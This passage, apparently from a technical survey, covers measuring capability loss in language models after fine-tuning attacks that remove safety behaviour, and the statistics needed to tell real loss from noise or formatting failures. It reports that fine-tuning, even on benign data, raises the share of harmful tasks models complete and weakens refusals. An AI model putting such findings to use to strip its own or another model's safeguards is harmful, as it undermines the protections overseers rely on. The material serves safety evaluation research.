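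The same pattern appeared when the researchers fine-tuned Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on examples of solving tasks by writing code. Its success rate on ordinary tasks rose from 50.8% to 83.9%, and the share of harmful tasks it completed rose from 50.2% to 77.8%. Safety can also fall without any gain in ability. After the same kind of training, Llama's score on ordinary tasks stayed at 71.8%, but the share of harmful tasks it completed rose from 43.4% to 66.1%.

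Only some harmless data has this effect. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* found that general instruction-following data often weakened refusals, while data for a specific task mostly changed them by no more than a few points. One popular instruction dataset weakened refusals in all 21 models trained on it with LoRA. Hahm and colleagues may have found a larger effect from task data because they measured what agents did as well as whether the agents refused.

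Training on tool use can also hide capability loss. Suppose an attacker's training data combines harmful examples with ordinary demonstrations of tool use. The original model scores 20% on an agentic test and the attacked model scores 25%, so there seems to be no loss. If a control trained only on the tool-use demonstrations scores 35%, the harmful examples probably lowered the attacked model's score by 10 points. Evaluators should therefore include the attack's tool-use demonstrations in the benign fine-tuning control and add a second agentic test that doesn't resemble the training data.

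## Separating real loss from noise and formatting failures

A fine-tuned model can score lower than the original without being any less capable. The test may happen to include questions that suit it badly, it may do worse than usual on that run by chance, or the scoring software may fail to recognize some of its correct answers. Statistics can show how large a drop chance could produce. To find misread answers, evaluators have to rescore the model's outputs and read some of them.

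### The margin of error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample of all the questions it could have contained. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, then

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error. The table gives this margin in points for three tests. The margin on a difference applies when an evaluator compares the averages of two models with similar scores. The last column uses the formula of Ho and colleagues, with guessing included for the two multiple-choice tests, to predict the fall if a model lost half a unit of ability.

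| Test | Questions | Score | Margin on the score | Margin on a difference | Predicted fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 1,172 | 95% | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 65% | 6.6 | 9.4 | 9.3 |
| Agentic set | 40 | 50% | 15.5 | 21.9 | 12.2 |

The tests with the largest predicted falls are also the noisiest, because hard questions and agentic tasks are expensive to write and run, so these tests have few items. A 2.9-point fall on ARC Challenge is probably real, while a 12-point fall on 40 agentic tasks could easily be chance. MMLU-Pro is a good compromise. At a score of 59%, its margin of error is 0.9 points on the full set of about 12,000 questions. On the 560 questions that Hossain and colleagues used, it is 4.1 points, not much less than the 5.9-point drop their 10% utility bound allows.

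The usual formula for confidence intervals is unreliable for small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated many small evaluations with known true accuracy. With 100 questions, the 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The formula works worst near 0% and 100%. If an agent fails all 30 attempts at a task, the margin is zero, as if success were impossible. The paper recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which standard statistics software can calculate. For 0 successes in 30 attempts, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 11%. For 2 successes in 40, it runs from 1% to 17%, while the usual formula gives an impossible range of −2% to 12%.

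These calculations assume that the questions are independent. Treating ten attempts at each of 40 tasks as 400 separate tasks would wrongly shrink the margin of error at a 50% score from 15.5 points to 4.9. Averaging the attempts at each task, then calculating the standard error from the 40 averages, avoids this mistake. Questions that share a passage or a scenario are not independent either. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by assuming independence.

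### Comparing answers question by question

Evaluators can detect smaller losses by comparing the two models' answers to each question. Suppose the original model gets 129 of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions right (65.2%) and the fine-tuned copy gets 117 right (59.1%):

| | Fine-tuned copy right | Fine-tuned copy wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 107 | 22 |
| Original wrong | 10 | 59 |

McNemar's test uses only the 32 questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. If fine-tuning had not changed the model's accuracy, each of these questions would be equally likely to favour either model, and the chance that 22 or more would favour the original is 2.5%. If the evaluator compares the two averages instead, the chance of a drop this large is about 11%, so the same data are much weaker evidence of a loss.

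Pairing helps because an unusually hard set of questions lowers both models' scores. Comparing averages counts that shared effect as separate noise in each score, while a paired comparison cancels much of it. In this example, the drop is 6.1 points, and pairing cuts its margin of error from 9.5 points to 5.5.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether compressing a model reduced its accuracy. It uses a one-sided version of McNemar's test, which pairs the original and compressed models' results on each question. With about 20,000 questions, the test detected a drop of only 0.3 points in a compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B. The paper estimates that ignoring the pairing typically overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2, assuming that compression changes the result on about 10% of questions. A damaging fine-tune will probably change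 more results, which would make pairing less helpful.

Some results change even when the model stays the same. When Kübler and colleagues ran the same Llama 3.1 8B model twice, 1.3% of its results changed from right to wrong or the reverse. Different hardware or serving software changed 2.4% to 2.8% of results, with almost no effect on overall accuracy. The number of changed results is therefore poor evidence of damage. In one compressed version, 8.7% of results changed and accuracy didn't fall, while in another, 9.0% changed and accuracy fell by 0.8 points. The evaluator needs to know how many results changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right.

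A paired comparison relies on results that changed, and easy tests usually have fewer of them. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) reports that one compression method changed 8% to 16% of results on MMLU but only 3% to 6% on PIQA, which is easier.

An evaluator who runs several tests and reports the largest drop also has to correct for the number of tests. If fine-tuning did no damage, seven independent tests with a 5% threshold would still produce at least one "significant" drop about 30% of the time. Kübler and colleagues correct for this by simulation. They replace each changed result with a coin toss, find the largest drop relative to its noise across all the tests, and repeat this many times to see how often chance alone produces a drop as large as the observed one.

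A model may have lost capability even if the drop in its score isn't statistically significant. A drop of 2 points with a margin of error of 5.5 points is compatible with both no loss and a loss of 7 points. The report should give the confidence interval as well as the result of the significance test.

### Repeated runs and pass@k

A model that samples its words may answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. Averaging several answers per question reduces this noise, but it can't make up for having too few questions. In Miller's example with 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, the true difference would have to be 13.2 points for an evaluator to have an 80% chance of detecting it with one answer per question. Ten answers per question reduce this to 7.5 points. Under the same assumptions, unlimited answers would reduce it only to about 6.6.

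Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this changes the behaviour the evaluator is trying to measure. Lowering it may not remove the noise either. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models in two harnesses, each at two temperatures, on the 500 software problems in SWE-Bench Verified. They ran every combination ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and scores still varied at a temperature of zero.

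Small differences early in a run can decide its outcome. In one case, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens. One then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation between runs on 500 tasks, detecting a 2-point difference takes about nine runs of each agent, and a 1-point difference takes 36. On 40 similar tasks, scores would vary about 3.5 times as much from run to run, so detecting even a 10-point drop would take about five runs of each model. Extra runs give a more precise result for those 40 tasks, but they don't show how the models would do on others.

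The way the evaluator combines repeated attempts also changes the apparent loss. Besides pass@5, where one success in five attempts is enough, Bjarnason and colleagues report pass^5, the chance that all five succeed. These are the results for two different agents:

| Agent | One attempt | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |

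If the weaker agent were a damaged copy of the stronger one, its retention would be 54% on single attempts, 69% on pass@5 and 32% on pass^5. Pass^5 is the most relevant measure when a failed attempt has serious consequences.

### Several fine-tuned copies

A paired test on thousands of questions can show that one fine-tuned copy is worse than the original, but estimating how much damage the same attack would do if run again requires several copies trained with different random seeds.

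Fraser and colleagues studied both kinds of variation using 150 fine-tuned checkpoints of small Llama and Mistral models. They gave each model the same 440 harmful requests five times, and the share it complied with generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. If capability scores vary in the same way, fine-tuned copies need more repeat runs than the baseline does. Different seeds added further variation. Higher temperatures raised average compliance in the Llama models, but the ranges overlapped so much that a researcher with only one copy could have concluded that higher temperatures lowered it.

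To estimate the loss from an attack, the evaluator should treat each fine-tuned copy as one observation. Suppose the original model scores 65% on GPQA Diamond and five fine-tuned copies score 53%, 55%, 58%, 61% and 63%. The average drop is 7 points. The 95% margin is about 5 points, because with only five copies it is 2.78 standard errors instead of 1.96. If the evaluator had trained only one of these copies, the measured drop could have been anywhere from 2 to 12 points.

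### Wrong answers and unreadable answers

A fine-tuned model may give the right answer in a form that the scoring software can't read. The evaluator should first count the replies from the original and fine-tuned models from which the software couldn't extract an answer. If the count is higher after fine-tuning, the evaluator can rescore both models' replies with a more tolerant parser or a language-model judge. The evaluator should also check a sample by hand, because a tolerant parser may pick up an option letter that appears in the reply but isn't the model's answer.

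Hossain and colleagues separated formatting failures from real loss for the Llama 3 8B model with the TAR defence, which scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the undefended model. The TAR model gave no answer letter in 22% of its replies, often writing out the text of an option instead, while the undefended model always gave a letter. They attribute 8 points of the 27-point drop to formatting, although rescoring with a judge raised the score by only 6 points, to 24%. By either estimate, formatting does not account for about 20 points of the drop.

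The replies the software could read also point to a real loss. If all of the model's original 18% came from the 78% of replies with a letter, about 23% of those replies were correct. If the 6 points gained by rescoring came from the other 22% of replies, about 27% of that group were correct. Both figures are far below 45%, so the model did badly whether or not it followed the format. For other models, the judge made little difference, agreeing with the simple parser 98.4% of the time.

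Changing the prompt can test whether a model scores low only because it copies the worked examples. Two other defended Llama models had been copying them, but when Hossain and colleagues removed the examples, the models still scored only 8% and 7% on MMLU-Pro. One model repeated the same word or the list of options, and the other refused many questions and got others wrong.

Comparing likelihood scoring with generated answers helps separate a loss of knowledge from a failure to express it. Both methods should use the same prompt, with the options shown. If a model's generated score falls from 70% to 50% but the correct letter is still the most probable on 69% of questions, the model has probably kept most of the knowledge it needs to choose an answer. The evaluator still has to read the replies to see whether the model used the wrong format, rambled or stopped early. If both scores fall by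 similar amounts, formatting is an unlikely explanation.

A formatting failure can still matter in use. A person can understand a multiple-choice answer that omits the option letter, but an agent's harness can't run a malformed command. Reports should therefore give both the strict and the tolerant score.

### Whether the model still reasons

A reasoning model can also lose accuracy because it stops reasoning before it answers, as FAR.AI's fine-tuned R1 model did. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) tests small reasoning models for this every 100 steps during ordinary fine-tuning. Its measures distinguish models that still reason but answer wrongly from models that no longer produce valid reasoning.

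An evaluator can make a similar distinction by recording whether each reply contains complete reasoning, then calculating accuracy separately for replies with and without it. Suppose the original model always reasons and scores 70%. The fine-tuned copy reasons on only 40% of questions. It gets 68% of those right and 45% of the rest, so its overall score is 0.4 × 68% + 0.6 × 45%, or about 54%. Most of the 16-point drop seems to come from answering without reasoning. But the copy may reason mainly on easier questions, so the evaluator should also check the original model's accuracy on each group of questions.

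A useful follow-up is to ask both models explicitly to reason before answering. If the copy's score returns to nearly 70%, it has kept the ability but stopped using it by default. If it writes long reasoning and still scores 54%, its reasoning has probably got worse.

### Suppressed and erased ability

Briefly retraining a model on harmless data can show whether it still has an ability that prompting doesn't bring back. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tested this by training a model on invented biographies of 100,000 people, so that they knew exactly which facts it had learned. They taught it to answer questions about those people, then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

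The researchers then retrained copies of the model on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for the model saved after 150 steps and to 96% for the one saved at the end of training. The retraining data didn't contain the answers to the test questions, so the model must have kept those facts while losing the ability to use them.

Longer fine-tuning can do more lasting damage. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found two processes in a similar experiment. Training on new facts first shifted the model's internal representations of the old facts in a common direction, which hid the facts but left the differences between them mostly intact. Slower changes then eroded individual facts. In one experiment, recall of old facts collapsed, partly recovered as training on the new facts continued, and later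 declined again. A single accuracy score can't distinguish hidden facts from erased ones, which is another reason to test several checkpoints.

The speed of relearning is further evidence of whether a capability is really lost. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) removed some rules from an artificial grammar during fine-tuning and later retrained the network on the full grammar. After moderate fine-tuning, the network relearned most of the suppressed rules much faster than a new network could learn them. After long fine-tuning, that advantage had largely disappeared.

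The retraining data should be harmless and contain neither the test questions nor the facts needed to answer them. It doesn't always have to resemble the lost material. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that apparently erased knowledge could re-emerge in networks trained on logical formulas, even when the later training data was unrelated to it.

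The original model needs the same retraining as a control, because the extra data might improve any model's score. Suppose the original scores 65% and the attacked copy 45%, and after identical retraining they score 66% and 62%. The gap has shrunk from 20 points to 4, so most of the lost ability was probably suppressed rather than erased. If the gap had stayed at 20 points, the ability would more likely have been erased, though the retraining data might also have been unsuitable or too limited.

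These experiments used harmless fine-tuning, mostly on artificial data, and none measured how much capability returns after an adversarial fine-tune. They support using retraining as a diagnostic, but they don't show what share of the losses in earlier attack studies was reversible. The main result should still be the attacked model's score before retraining, since retraining produces a different model and may also bring back some refusals.
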